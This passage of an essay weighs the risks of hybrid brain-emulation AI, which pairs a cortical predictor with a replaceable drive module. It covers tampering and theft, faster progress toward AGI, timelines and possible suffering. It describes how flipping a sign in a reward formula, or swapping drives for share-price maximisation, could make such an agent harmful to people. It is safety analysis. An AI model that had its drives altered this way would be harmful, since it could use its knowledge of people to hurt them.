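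But anyone else with access could change the rules too. In Yoshida and Man's formula, a minus sign in front of the 0.5 would turn a partner's hunger from a loss of about 1.5 into a gain of about 1.5, so the agent would benefit from starving its partner. A hybrid changed this way would keep its knowledge of people, which would make it better at hurting them.

An employer might make less dramatic changes that are legal, such as removing the hybrid's need for rest, weakening its need for companionship and adding a reward for finishing tasks. Each change might seem reasonable, but together they would remove much of what made the hybrid resemble the person. Byrnes describes an extreme version, in which someone gives an emulation ten times as many cortical neurons and replaces all its innate drives with a desire to maximise a company's share price.

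For this reason, Byrnes would like an emulation of a clever, kind person, with inner workings that nobody understood and that broke if anyone tampered with them. Thieves couldn't alter such a copy, but its owners couldn't correct it either. Byrnes doesn't think there is a practical way to build one. A hybrid would be nearly the opposite, because its designers would deliberately make the drive module replaceable.

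Designers could sign the drive module cryptographically and build computers that run only the signed version. That would stop a careless or dishonest employee, but not a thief running a stolen predictor on other machines. Training the predictor and drive module together until neither worked well alone would make theft less useful, but it would also make legitimate repairs harder. An emulated module offers only a little more protection. A thief might not know which of its numbers to change, but could replace the whole module with a hand-built one.

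A brain-like AGI designed from scratch has the same weakness, since its reward function is also a short piece of code. The hybrid is therefore no safer against theft than a design from scratch, and a full emulation would be safer only until someone understood it.

### Capabilities may come first

Building a hybrid might help other people build dangerous AI before it produced anything trustworthy. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* warns that emulation technology could also lead to less safe kinds of AI. The essay against emulation research argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do more harm than good. A partial emulation could already contain powerful learning methods, which other developers would copy and train for any purpose they liked. By this argument, even a successful hybrid would be harmful, because it is a partial emulation.

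Investors are already funding such efforts. The startup Flourish is reverse-engineering real neurons in the hope of making AI that uses much less power. It has raised $500 million from Jeff Bezos and others at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). The essay quotes one of the company's neuroscientists as wanting to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

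Byrnes's apparent reply to the essay distinguishes research on the cortex from research on human drives. AI developers need a powerful learning algorithm, so discoveries about the cortex could help them, but they can build AGI without knowing how drives work. Research on drives therefore seems much less likely to speed up AGI, and it won't happen by default. By the reply's estimate, the steering subsystem has a few thousand groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. The essay's author agrees that work on reward functions sounds fairly safe, but doubts it will solve the problem, because it avoids the question of how intelligence works.

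The overall effect on AI progress may be small. The April 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. That figure is very rough, but a small effect is plausible because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without much help from neuroscience. The risk would be greater if a predictor revealed how the cortex learns, which today's predictors aren't designed to do.

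A hybrid might also arrive too late to matter. The Transmitter reports that Stanford's scientists won't finish collecting data until about 2031, while many forecasters expect AGI before 2030. Full human emulation is further away. Asimov Press expects the first emulations of animals such as fruit flies within years, but davidad's plan for human emulation before 2040 assumed unlimited funding, so with ordinary funding even the 2040s may be optimistic. According to the memo, superintelligent AI would still need at least six months to produce a human emulation, and more likely over a year, because much of the work is physical.

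Nick Bostrom has argued that even if emulation came first, people would probably go on to build a more powerful AGI from scratch, so they would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. A hybrid could have the same drawback unless it helped make the second transition safer. Its drive module might help, since designers could reuse a well-tested set of social drives in an AGI whose learner was built without brain recordings.

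### Whether it could suffer

The drive module may also make a hybrid able to suffer. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that feeling originates in the brainstem, where it registers how well the body is meeting its needs. Children born with almost no cortex can still laugh and cry, which fits this view, although many neuroscientists think that consciousness depends on the cortex. If Solms is right, a cortical predictor probably feels nothing when it forecasts the activity of a thirsty person, but might begin to feel thirst once someone connects it to an emulated brainstem. It is harder to say whether a hand-built module of a few equations would have the same effect. This matters for testing as well as for everyday use, because 3,000 trials of how a hybrid behaves when frightened or lonely could mean 3,000 episodes of fear or loneliness. Designers could reduce the risk by keeping the hybrid's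 drives mild, which should also make it less likely to take someone else's water.
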